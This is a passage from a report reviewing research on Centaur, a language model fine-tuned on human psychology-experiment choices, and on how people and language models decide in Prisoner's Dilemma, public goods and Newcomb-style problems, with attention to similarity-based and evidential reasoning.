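Paying a dollar or keeping it is also a choice between two simple actions, and a trained assistant may have a strong tendency to choose the generous option. If so, its choice to pay could be fixed before it writes anything, and it could then produce an argument about how alike the players are, much as it produced one for turning up the volume. The argument is more likely to matter if the model has to work out c from unfamiliar facts. One could test whether it matters with Jia and Mu's method, by changing "the other player reasons as I do" to "the other player tosses a coin" and having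 the model continue. If the model still paid, the original sentence probably didn't determine its choice, and a person who had paid because of that sentence couldn't count it as a step they shared with the model.

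## Centaur, a model trained on ten million human choices

A developer who wants a model to decide as people do could train it on human decisions instead of general human writing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe such a model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They say it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". Critics have mostly disputed the words "simulate" and "any".

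The training data, Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues picked experiments that had public choice-by-choice records and could be put into words without losing much information, and they transcribed each experiment by hand. Each text covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, the text begins with an explanation that the participant will be planting trees in two gardens. For each tree, it then gives a description, the key the participant pressed to plant or reject it, and the resulting points.

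Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had pretrained on ordinary text. They left its roughly 70 billion parameters alone and added a few adjustable ones beside them. Where a layer of Llama turns an input X into XW, the same layer of Centaur produces

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the new matrices and α sets how much they count. The matrices are very thin, so they add only 0.15% to the number of parameters. Centaur went through Psych-101 once, which took about five days on a single chip. The training program counted errors only on the participants' choices, so Centaur learned to predict what people did and not how the instructions were worded.

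### How well it predicts

Binz and colleagues score a prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the participant made. Lower scores are better, with a perfect prediction scoring 0 and a 50/50 guess between two options scoring 0.69. They tested the model on the 10% of participants they held out from each experiment, and on experiments that weren't in Psych-101.

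| | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Altered task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The 14 cognitive models, which include a model of how people weigh gambles, together cover most of the experiments. Centaur beat them in every experiment but one. A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%.

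The new cover story was for the "two-step task". In the usual version, the participant picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other, and on arrival the participant picks an alien who may have treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets and kept the structure. For the altered structure, Binz and colleagues used a game with three options. Psych-101 has similar games with two options and others with more than three, so this was a fairly small change. They had deliberately left logical reasoning out of Psych-101, and they knew of no cognitive model that could sensibly be applied to it.

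The comparison favours Centaur in one respect. Psychologists normally fit a cognitive model to each participant separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted each model with one set of parameters for everybody, because they wanted to predict the choices of new participants. Centaur's input includes everything a new participant has done so far in the session, so its predictions can reflect that person's caution or tendency to repeat choices.

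### Predicting a choice and producing one

All these scores measure how well Centaur predicts the next choice from a participant's real earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* why this is easier than behaving like a participant from start to finish. In one of their tasks, a player chooses between two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first machine pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, but after round 50 these rates swap without warning.

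Suppose a participant plays the first machine until round 55 and the second from then on. A program that ignores the payouts and always predicts a repeat of the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. It does this well only because it is given the participant's actual choices up to each round. If the same program plays the game itself, it stays with its first machine in every round.

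In principle, the two abilities go together. Leaving out the payouts, the probability of a whole session is the product of the probabilities of its choices:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

A model that got every factor exactly right would therefore produce each possible session as often as people do. Real models get the factors slightly wrong, and these errors matter more when they play alone. When Centaur is predicting a participant's choices, the text always continues with the participant's real choice, so a mistake affects only one round. When Centaur plays alone, its own choice goes into the text and influences its later choices. If each choice has a 1% chance of being one that no person would make, 63% of 100-round sessions will contain at least one such choice, and from then on the model is continuing a record unlike any it trained on.

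In the slot-machine game, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less well to the swap when it played alone. In some runs it chose the first machine throughout, and in others it switched between the two seemingly at random. Namazova and colleagues compared it here with a simple learning program, not with human players, though people normally switch within several rounds.

They did use human data for the horizon task, which was in Centaur's training set. Players have either one or six free choices between two slot machines, and people explore more when they have six. Centaur predicted these players about as well as a specialist model did, but when it played on its own, the number of remaining choices didn't affect it as it affects people. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur wasn't trained on, players must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when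 it changes. A specialist model did better than Centaur at both predicting and playing, and Centaur kept using old rules and stopped using correct ones much more often than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, which they call a much stronger test than prediction, and got better results. On the horizon task it averaged 54.12 points against 52.78 for people, and they found that it explored to a similar degree. Players can earn similar amounts while playing quite differently, but the two teams' findings about exploration conflict. On the two-step task, Centaur's sessions had the same spread of learning styles as people's. In another test, it predicted other players' behavior in economic games. It was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about an artificial player, which the original human participants had also struggled to predict.

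Playing alone is closer to what the money game requires. A model deciding whether to pay has no record of my earlier choices, so skill at predicting the next choice from earlier ones doesn't help it. To choose as I would, it has to work out the choice from the situation alone.

But behaving like people in general isn't enough either. Centaur makes each choice at random, using the probabilities it has learned. Even if it paid exactly as often as people do, c would be 0 for a player who knew that rate, as it was for the two agents who each paid 90% of the time.

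### Accuracy without a task

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when Xie and Zhu removed the task description, but it did worse than those models on other tasks when they removed the history of choices.

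Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur might be guessing the task from whatever text was left, so they went further. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and tried three changes:

- With the instructions deleted, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- With a false instruction to press J every time, it again beat them on all four.
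- With everything deleted except the list of keys pressed, it beat them on two.

They conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it was never shown to the participants, who were following the real instructions. The text therefore showed them pressing keys other than the one the false instruction called for. A sensible person asked to predict their next key would also have trusted that record over the instruction.

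The result with only the list of keys is harder to dismiss, because the list contains nothing about trees or points. Centaur must have been relying on habits such as repeating or alternating keys. It still predicted significantly better with the full text than with any of the altered versions, so it does make some use of the task.

A predictor that works from my habits is like the predictor in Newcomb's problem that relied on my past choices. It doesn't follow my reasoning, so if I met a new reason to choose differently, its predictions would reflect that only after I had chosen.

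### Performance no person could produce

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur on things people can't do. O'Grady (2025) reported the results in *Science* under the headline *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. In a short-term memory test, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, the researchers could get it to respond in 1 millisecond. Bowers concludes that Centaur can't be trusted outside its training data.

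*Centaur: A model without a theory*, the group's critique, argues that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind and that nobody had given it severe tests. It adds that even a model without these faults might explain nothing, because predicting behaviour isn't the same as explaining it. Bowers compares Centaur and a person to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time but work quite differently inside.

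For a functional reasoner, the digits are a bigger problem than the clocks. Two clocks that always agree compute the same function by different procedures, as two makes of calculator do. But a model that recites 256 digits gives an answer that people don't, so it computes a different function in that situation. This difference may not matter for a one-line offer of $1 for $3, but it could matter for a long argument about how alike the two players are, because a person may accept the conclusion only after losing track of an earlier step, while Centaur still has access to every word.

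Binz and colleagues presented Centaur's prediction of response times as a success. People take longer over choices they are less sure about. Centaur's uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities it gave to each option, accounted for 87% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the cognitive models'. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reply that this result only repeats Centaur's good fit to choices. The uncertainty depends entirely on the choice probabilities, so a model that predicts choices well will also do well on this measure, however it works inside.

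### Matching brain recordings

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal states with brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They gave Centaur the text of each session and recorded its internal state before every choice and after every result. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear formula to predict the region's activity from Centaur's state, then tested it on a part of the session they had held back. Centaur's states predicted the activity better than Llama's did, even though Centaur's training included no brain data.

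A second analysis used brain scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences, mainly to check that training on experiments hadn't weakened Llama's existing match to brain activity. It hadn't. Centaur matched the scans very slightly better than Llama overall (p = 0.045), but the difference wasn't significant at any single layer.

A match like this could come from a common cause. When a participant finds treasure, their brain reacts, and the same find is recorded in Centaur's input text. Any system that keeps track of wins and losses will have internal states that correlate with the brain's, however it uses the information.

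The improvement over Llama is better evidence, because both models received the same text. Perhaps learning to predict people's choices led Centaur to track some of the things people track, such as how much reward each option has given. But two players can track the same thing and use it differently, like the reasoners who share a model of how often people pay but disagree about whether to pay.

The standard cognitive model, which psychologists designed to explain how people do this task, predicted brain activity much less well than either language model. Binz and colleagues attribute this to Centaur's much richer states. If so, a model could score well on this measure by having many numbers to predict from, without deciding as people do.

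Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how easy it is to match human brain activity. They gave ordinary language models an example of activity levels in 14 brain regions and had them write new levels for every choice in the two-step task. They report that these levels were highly similar to human scans, though the models had no special training. However, they compared the pattern across regions at each moment. If some regions are always more active than others, a model could score well by repeating the example. Binz and colleagues predicted how each region's activity rose and fell over the session, which can't be done by repeating a fixed pattern.

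Stronger evidence would come from changing Centaur's internal state, as researchers did with Claude's Texas features. Suppose one part of that state tracks how much reward an option has been giving, and matches a brain signal that does the same. If increasing that part's activity made Centaur choose the option more often, by about as much as people do when their brain signal is stronger, the match would at least involve something that drives the choice in both.

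### Replies and later work

The team has made some concessions. According to Pirolli's *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a 2024 draft presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and the published paper tempered this claim. The published version describes turning the model into a unified theory as the next step. Pirolli thinks Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". The Debrief quotes Binz saying that the model "needs to be externally validated", and reports that the team plans to quadruple the training data.

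In the *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues also respond to the complaint that prediction explains nothing, by using Centaur to improve a rule for how people choose. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the rule that people choose the product with more good ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. This rule fitted people's choices much worse than Centaur did (181.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better). The researchers found that, in the choices Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not, people sometimes followed the best expert even without a tie. They changed the rule to a weighted average of the two strategies, which scored 71.7.

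This is a good use for Centaur, but it also shows that a one-line formula can fit the choices as well as a 70-billion-parameter model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes another case, a method called GeCCo in which a language model writes short programs that imitate participants. According to the same survey, these programs matched or beat Centaur. A good fit therefore can't show which steps people use.

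Da Pelo and colleagues claim that ordinary language models come close to Centaur on the two-step task if they can look up information about its rewards. The best scored about 0.54, against Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). The researchers warn that the two scores come from different methods. A bigger problem is that the models could look up the current round's reward, which a participant doesn't know when choosing. When the researchers removed it, the scores of the two models they report rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to coin-flipping, so we can learn little about Centaur from the comparison.

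Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on Centaur, ran a more careful test in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. They measured both people's scores and how they play, such as how often a player repeats a choice after a win. On three tasks, Centaur differed from people by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, while three leading models of 2025 differed by between 1.07 and 1.65. The researchers also trained a program to tell people from machines. It classified 44% of Centaur's sessions as human, and at most 20% of the other models'. Its training data did not include Centaur, which may have helped Centaur pass.

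Rmus and colleagues describe these as measures of process, but they are all patterns in the choices. In this report's terms, they test more of the decision function without revealing the procedure. The team also trained other models to match the patterns directly. The average distance fell to 0.22 on the task a model had trained on, but was 0.66 on a different task. Those models had learned to match people on the measures used in training, but not to play as people do more generally.

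Others now use Centaur as a stand-in for people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from fifty experiments in which Centaur played every participant. The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments and report that such theories can carry over to people. That would be surprising if Centaur's unaided choices had nothing human about them. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) sets a harder problem, with tasks that include games about sharing money. A model must predict what a person will do in one task from what they did in a different one, so it can't succeed just by continuing a run of key presses.

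### One function or two?

The best evidence that Centaur has learned part of the human decision function is that it handles the magic carpets and the third slot machine and, like people, has difficulty predicting an artificial player. Its fairly human style of play in the tests by Rmus and colleagues also supports this view. The failure to leave a machine that has stopped paying, the errors in card sorting and the 256 digits suggest that it learned a different function that happens to agree with people's on familiar tasks. The good predictions from bare lists of keys suggest why the two agree so often, since a person's earlier choices are a good guide to the next one. The brain recordings fit either view.

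An experimenter could separate the two by making the history and the task favor different choices. People would play the two slot machines for 50 rounds, long enough to settle on the better one. The experimenter would then tell half of them that from now on each point costs them money. Most people who understood would presumably switch machines at once, but the experimenter would have to check this with real players. Centaur would read the same sessions, up to and including the announcement, and then make the next choice.

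Centaur will stay with the old machine if it is mainly extending the record, but will switch about as often as people do if it computes what they compute. Only the first choice after the announcement is a clean test, because once the text includes a switch, a model that repeats the last choice will get the following rounds right too. The experimenter should also try announcements that people would ignore, such as a change in the colour of the machines, to catch a model that switches whenever it reads something new. Finally, Centaur should play all the rounds itself, so that it has no human choices to rely on.

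## People and language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem

The other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike a slot machine, may be reasoning about you, and people have never agreed on how that should affect your choice.

In 1983, Hofstadter had 20 friends play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each friend chose once, and that choice counted against each of the other 19. Each pairing paid both players $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected, while a lone defector got $5. Six friends cooperated and earned $15 each, and 14 defected and earned $43 each. They would have earned $57 each if all 20 had cooperated, and $19 each if all had defected.

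Not all of the six cooperated for Hofstadter's reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 earned by cooperating than about $10 earned by defecting, a preference that doesn't depend on what anyone else concludes. The superrational argument didn't have to convince everybody for cooperating to pay more than universal defection. Suppose a player expects the others to defect unless they follow the same reasoning. If at least seven of the other 19 follow it, the player earns at least $21 by cooperating, compared with $19 if everyone defects.

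### What people do when they don't know

Hofstadter's friends were less cooperative than most experimental subjects. David Sally's 1995 review, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found an average cooperation rate of 47% in experiments published between 1958 and 1992, though in many of these the players could talk or play more than once.

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, had students play a series of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, each against a different person. Sometimes they told the student what the other player had chosen. Students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

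This is odd if people simply have a fixed level of kindness or fairness, since the rate under uncertainty should then fall between 3% and 16%. It is what one would expect from an evidential reasoner. My choice may be evidence about the other player's until I learn what she chose, at which point c is 0 and I may as well take the extra money. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking", meaning that people act as if they could influence the other player without believing that they can. But they also thought that people under uncertainty often fail to work through each possibility, and a student who never considers what to do if the other player defected would show the same pattern without thinking about similarity at all.

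Tversky had earlier found a more direct sign of evidential behaviour. In *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies*, George Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had students hold an arm in very cold water for as long as they could stand it, exercise, and then repeat the cold-water test. Between the two tests, they told the students that people have one of two types of heart, one of which is associated with a longer life. Some heard that people with the better heart can stand the cold for longer after exercise, and others heard the opposite. Most students changed their times in the direction that suggested they had the better heart. The experiment has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem, with changing their times equivalent to refraining from smoking. Only nine of the 38 students admitted having tried to change their times, so most either didn't notice what they were doing or didn't want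 to say so. A tickle defence seems unlikely to help people who know so little about their own motives.

In a voting experiment in the same paper, the students imagined that they supported one of two parties in an election. Some read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers, and others read that it would depend on voters who supported neither party. A single vote made almost no difference in either case. Students who thought supporters like themselves would decide the election were more willing to vote, and thought their party was more likely to win if they voted.

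Some writers on decision theory think real voters also reason this way. My vote will almost certainly not change the result, but if people who think like me all reach the same conclusion, our side may win or lose because of it. Critics reply that most people vote out of habit or duty and would do so whatever they thought of the argument. They also ask why so few people who want higher taxes voluntarily pay extra, since the same reasoning seems to apply. One answer is that when almost nobody pays extra, my paying would be very weak evidence that many others will. Still, voters who produce the argument only when asked to justify a habit resemble the model that argued itself into turning up the volume for "Baby Shark", and the argument isn't a step that their decisions share.

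People also disagree about Newcomb's problem. Shafir and Tversky offered 40 students one box containing $20 and another that might contain $250, depending on what a program predicted they would choose. The program was supposedly right 85% of the time, and 65% of the students took only the second box. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both boxes, which 39% favoured in David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, compared with 31% who favoured taking one.

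So there is no single human decision procedure for a model to share. One person pays out of kindness, another because they expect similar people to pay, and a third keeps the dollar because of the dominance argument. Suppose a model pays after working out that c is above 1/3. Its choice may be tied to the second person's choice, but not in this way to the first person's, even though the first person also pays.

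### Models that nobody has told about similarity

Many studies of models use repeated games, in which even a selfish player may cooperate now to get cooperation later. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten rounds at a time. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 kept defecting, even if the partner went back to cooperating. It also did badly at games in which the players have to coordinate, for instance by taking turns getting the outcome each prefers. It did better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, and people who played against this version more often believed they were playing a person.

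*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a tournament against 240 classical strategies, in which language models did at least as well as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. But when the researchers changed the partner's strategy mid-game, the models were slower than people to adjust.

The $1-for-$3 game has no later rounds, so reciprocity gives no reason to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason in writing first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports wide differences between models, but in games with several rounds, some of them against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. A model can plausibly be generous in those games and still defect when it plays only once.

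Even a single model's cooperation rate can depend on details that shouldn't matter. Multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change the choices of a player who wants as many points as possible. In *More at Stake* (2026), five models played a repeated dilemma at different payoff scales. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini did the opposite. The language of the prompt also affected cooperation. The paper concludes that a cooperation rate isn't a fixed trait of a model.

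A researcher can also push a model's cooperation rate towards the human one. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether five families of open models reproduce human cooperation over 100 rounds. It sensibly disguises the game by calling the two actions "blue" and "yellow". But the prompt also tells the model that it is a human with limited ability to compute the best strategy. If the model then cooperated about as often as people do, this might show only that it can imitate the person described in the prompt.

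As with Centaur, if I knew how often a model paid, the fact that it paid exactly as often as people do would give me no reason to pay. Changing a fact that matters to the argument for cooperation, and seeing whether the model's choice changes, is more informative. A superrational player cares whether the other player reasons as they do, while a kind player has no special reason to. Shafir and Tversky's experiment suggests one such test. If a model paid when it didn't know the other player's choice, but refused once it knew, whatever that choice was, kindness would be a poor explanation. Most researchers have instead varied what they tell the model about the other player.

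### Telling a model that it faces a copy

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a two-player public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, each player gets 10 points and decides how many to put in a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly. If I contribute a point, my partner and I each get 0.8 back, so I lose 0.2 and my partner gains 0.8. If there were only one round, an evidential reasoner would contribute when c, the expected increase in their partner's contribution for each point they contribute, was above 0.25.

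Long and Teplica told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves, by name. The second claim was false, since GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. When both players had instructions to maximize their own points, models contributed between 2.0 and 3.3 points more per round if told they were playing themselves. (A sentence in the paper describes a fall here, but its table shows a rise.) When both had instructions to put the common good first, models told they were playing themselves contributed between 0.4 and 2.8 points less.

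Similarity reasoning would predict the first result but not the second. Each point in the pool produces 1.6 points in total, so a model that cares about the common good should contribute all 10 points whoever it is playing, and learning that its partner is a copy gives it no reason to contribute less. Long and Teplica thought the prompts might be making the models suspicious by repeating the rules and the partner's name every round. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned "the SEVENTH reminder" in its written reasoning. When the researchers reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasoning, the effects became much smaller. When both players had selfish instructions, the differences then ranged from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 0.5.

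If a model's partner has the same name, this implies both that the partner is a copy of the model and that it will probably make the same choice. Cuhel, Za and Panos separated these two implications in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy whose choices were also correlated. This suggests that a shared name matters only as a sign that the partner will make the same choice.

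### Cooperation that rises with similarity

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, varied how similar they told a model the other player was. Nine models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points. They also told it that the other agent had the same information and was X% similar to it in decision-making, meaning how the two reason and reach conclusions in the same strategic problem. They raised X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and collected ten answers at each step.

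| | Similarity not mentioned | 80% similar | 100% similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | defects | cooperates 70% of the time | defects |
| GPT 5.4 mini | defects | defects | defects |
| GPT-4o (2024) | mixed | mixed | mixed |

The six models in the first row always defected at 0% and switched fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect, as a causal reasoner would.

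These payoffs have the same form as the money game, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, so cooperating is better when c is above 0.5. The models had to decide how to calculate c from X. In their written reasoning, they most often treated X as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. In that case c equals X, and the model should switch to cooperating at 50%. A few assumed that an agent that didn't match would do the opposite. The other agent then cooperates with probability X if the model does and 1 − X if it doesn't, so c is 2X − 1, and the model should switch at 75%. The observed switches are mostly between 50% and 75%, or a little above 75%.

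Other changes to the game support the idea that the models were weighing possible losses against gains. When Kundu and colleagues multiplied every payoff by 3 or by 10, little changed. This doesn't contradict *More at Stake*, because the game was one-shot and its smallest non-zero payoff was 1. When they instead added 3 points to what each player gained from the other's cooperation, the threshold for c fell to 0.2. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. The models cooperated less readily with more than two players, as one would expect when several others all have to cooperate.

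The written reasoning supported the same conclusion. A second model checked it for 17 kinds of justification. Appeals to the model's own payoff were common throughout, and superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. The choices changed with the similarity and the payoffs in roughly the way the reasoning implied, which suggests that the reasoning was not just a rationalization.

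### Similarity that means nothing

A careful evidential reasoner would consider where the similarity score came from. Kundu and colleagues told the models that it came from one of ten sources. Some were relevant, such as answers to Newcomb-like questions, and others much less so, such as a questionnaire about everyday interests. Two were pure noise: comparisons of random die rolls and of random coin tosses. The prompt encouraged the models to consider whether the source was relevant, but the source made little difference to most of them. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the dice and coins as uninformative, and even so, at 100% similarity DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

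Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated to some extent when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped defecting at the highest scores once the prompt named a source. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Such details can affect people too. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday.

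Models also overestimate how similar they are to other models. When the researchers showed a model another model's answers and reasoning, but not its own answers, it typically judged that the two models were very similar. It did so even for a very hard exam on which their answers differed a great deal. Models almost always defected when they received similarity scores based on their real agreement on that exam, but they cooperated much more when the scores were based on their own judgements.

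These experiments show that many models accept an argument from similarity, but on weak evidence. Even if a model reliably accepts the argument, it doesn't follow that I should pay it. Suppose somebody tells me and a model that we are 90% similar, and I know from past games that this model always pays when it hears that. I get $3 if I refuse and $2 if I pay. My c is 0 because I already know what the model will do, just as it is with the generous partner who pays 90% of the time whatever I do. The model pays because it expects me to reason as it does, and if I refuse, its belief about me is false. My choice is evidence about the model's choice only if I'm unsure what it will conclude and whatever leads me to one answer would tend to lead it to the same one.

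Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) start from this sort of uncertainty in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*. They point out that models predict their own future actions along with everything else, and they propose a theoretical agent that is unsure of its own decision algorithm. As the agent deliberates, it learns about itself, and if it has inferred that its partner behaves similarly, it also learns about the partner. They report that model agents planning this way settle into stable cooperation in simple dilemmas. This is compatible with the defection that Tewolde and colleagues found. According to Kundu and colleagues, agents in the newer study infer similarity from a history of play, whereas a model in a plain one-shot game has no history to use.

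In all these studies, the partner was another AI or an unspecified agent. A model might respond differently if told that a person reasons as it does, and it would have reason to, because people agree so little with each other.

### What models say about Newcomb's problem

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) tests models' decision theories through their answers to questions rather than their choices in a game. Some of the questions measure capability and have agreed answers, such as what EDT recommends in a given case. Others measure attitudes about what one should do, on which decision theorists disagree. Attitudes varied a lot among the models of that time, but the more capable models tended to favour EDT.

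The trend has continued, according to Kundu and colleagues, who quote Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 as finding that greater capability was associated with attitudes "more favorable to EDT". If models were just reproducing the mix of opinions in philosophical writing, one might expect more capable models to match philosophers more closely, and slightly more philosophers favor taking both boxes than taking one.

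*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's evaluation, suggests that the models may be moving towards something like FDT rather than EDT. The dataset contrasts EDT with CDT, and EDT and FDT agree on most of its questions, so a model that leaned towards FDT would score as favouring EDT. The commentary adds that Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT.

Cooper, one of the dataset's creators, replied by going through the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't consistently give the EDT answer. Excluding questions that also test something other than decision theory, there were 17. If the model were following FDT, it should depart from EDT mostly where the two theories disagree, but Cooper thinks they agree on 13 of the 17. Ordinary EDT and FDT clearly recommended different answers on only two.

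*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a standard case in which evidential and functional reasoners differ, a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The first box holds a thousand dollars. The predictor puts a million in the second only if it expects you to leave the thousand when you see the million. An evidential reasoner who sees the million takes both boxes, because leaving the thousand would give her no further evidence about what the second box contains. A functional reasoner leaves the thousand, because the prediction depended on what her decision function would do in exactly this situation.

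One of Cooper's 13 questions has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem, and Opus 4.7 gave the answer equivalent to refraining from smoking. An agent following FDT, or EDT with the tickle defence, would smoke. A single answer is weak evidence, but this one looks more like the behaviour of Quattrone and Tversky's students, who also acted to get good news about something they couldn't change.

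A person might take one box in a questionnaire and still keep the dollar in a game. Questionnaire answers are most useful for predicting how a model will respond if another player explicitly makes the argument for cooperation. A model that often gives evidential answers has at least learned to treat that argument as a reason to cooperate.

### Guessing what a chatbot will choose

Whether a person should pay also depends on what they believe about the model, since c is calculated from a player's own information. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) measured such beliefs. Subjects first made choices in nine problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategic games. They then predicted what a chatbot would choose in the same problems on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for predictions close to GPT-4o's average choice.

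In every problem, people's average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's own. People also expected the chatbot to choose much as they did, even when their own choices were unusual. Subjects with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

He and colleagues describe both errors in one formula. Let ω be the average person's preferred choice, b the gap between the chatbot's choice and that average, and θ the gap between my own preferred choice and the average. The chatbot chooses ω + b, but I predict

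ω + r·b + ρ·θ,

where r and ρ lie between 0 and 1. Someone who predicts perfectly has r = 1 and ρ = 0. For example, suppose the average person would give a stranger $5 and the chatbot gives $8. With r at 1/3 and ρ at 1/2, someone who would give $3 predicts that the chatbot will give $5, and someone who would give $7 predicts $7. Both are too low, and the difference between them comes entirely from their own preferences.

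If people carry this habit into the money game, they will overestimate c. Suppose a person would think the model 70% likely to pay if they found themselves paying, and 30% likely if they found themselves refusing. Their c is 0.4, so they pay. If the model actually pays 60% of the time against everyone, anyone who knew that would have a c of 0, and paying leaves the person a dollar worse off on average. The experiment doesn't show directly that people have conditional beliefs like these, because it compares the predictions of different people. A generous person might expect a generous chatbot without thinking that their own next choice is evidence about it.

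Some projection is reasonable when one knows very little. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that my own choice is a sample of one from the population and that I would be foolish to ignore it. Suppose I start out thinking that every cooperation rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. By a standard rule of probability, I should put the other player's chance of paying at 2/3 if I pay and at 1/3 if I refuse. My c is then exactly 1/3, which leaves me indifferent between paying $1 and keeping it. If I have seen n others play, c falls to 1/(n + 3), which is below 0.01 after 100 observations. This calculation assumes that the other player comes from the same population as I do. Results from He and colleagues suggest that people make that assumption too readily with a chatbot.

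### Believing that an AI has predicted you

A person might also think that their choice is evidence about an AI because the AI has predicted it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, gave 1,305 people versions of Newcomb's problem. In the main version, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants were told that an AI had already predicted their choice and that Box B held the $3 only if the AI had predicted that they would take Box B alone. They were told nothing about the AI's accuracy, and it made no real predictions.

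In the first study, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel supposedly determined the contents. In the second, 45% did so, or 42% after exchanging messages with a chatbot, compared with 15.3% under random conditions. Across the two studies, mentioning AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39. Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their behaviour. This figure is probably too high, because some people gave up the dollar even when a wheel had decided, which no decision theory recommends. The increase over the random conditions, between 15 and 30 percentage points, is a better measure.

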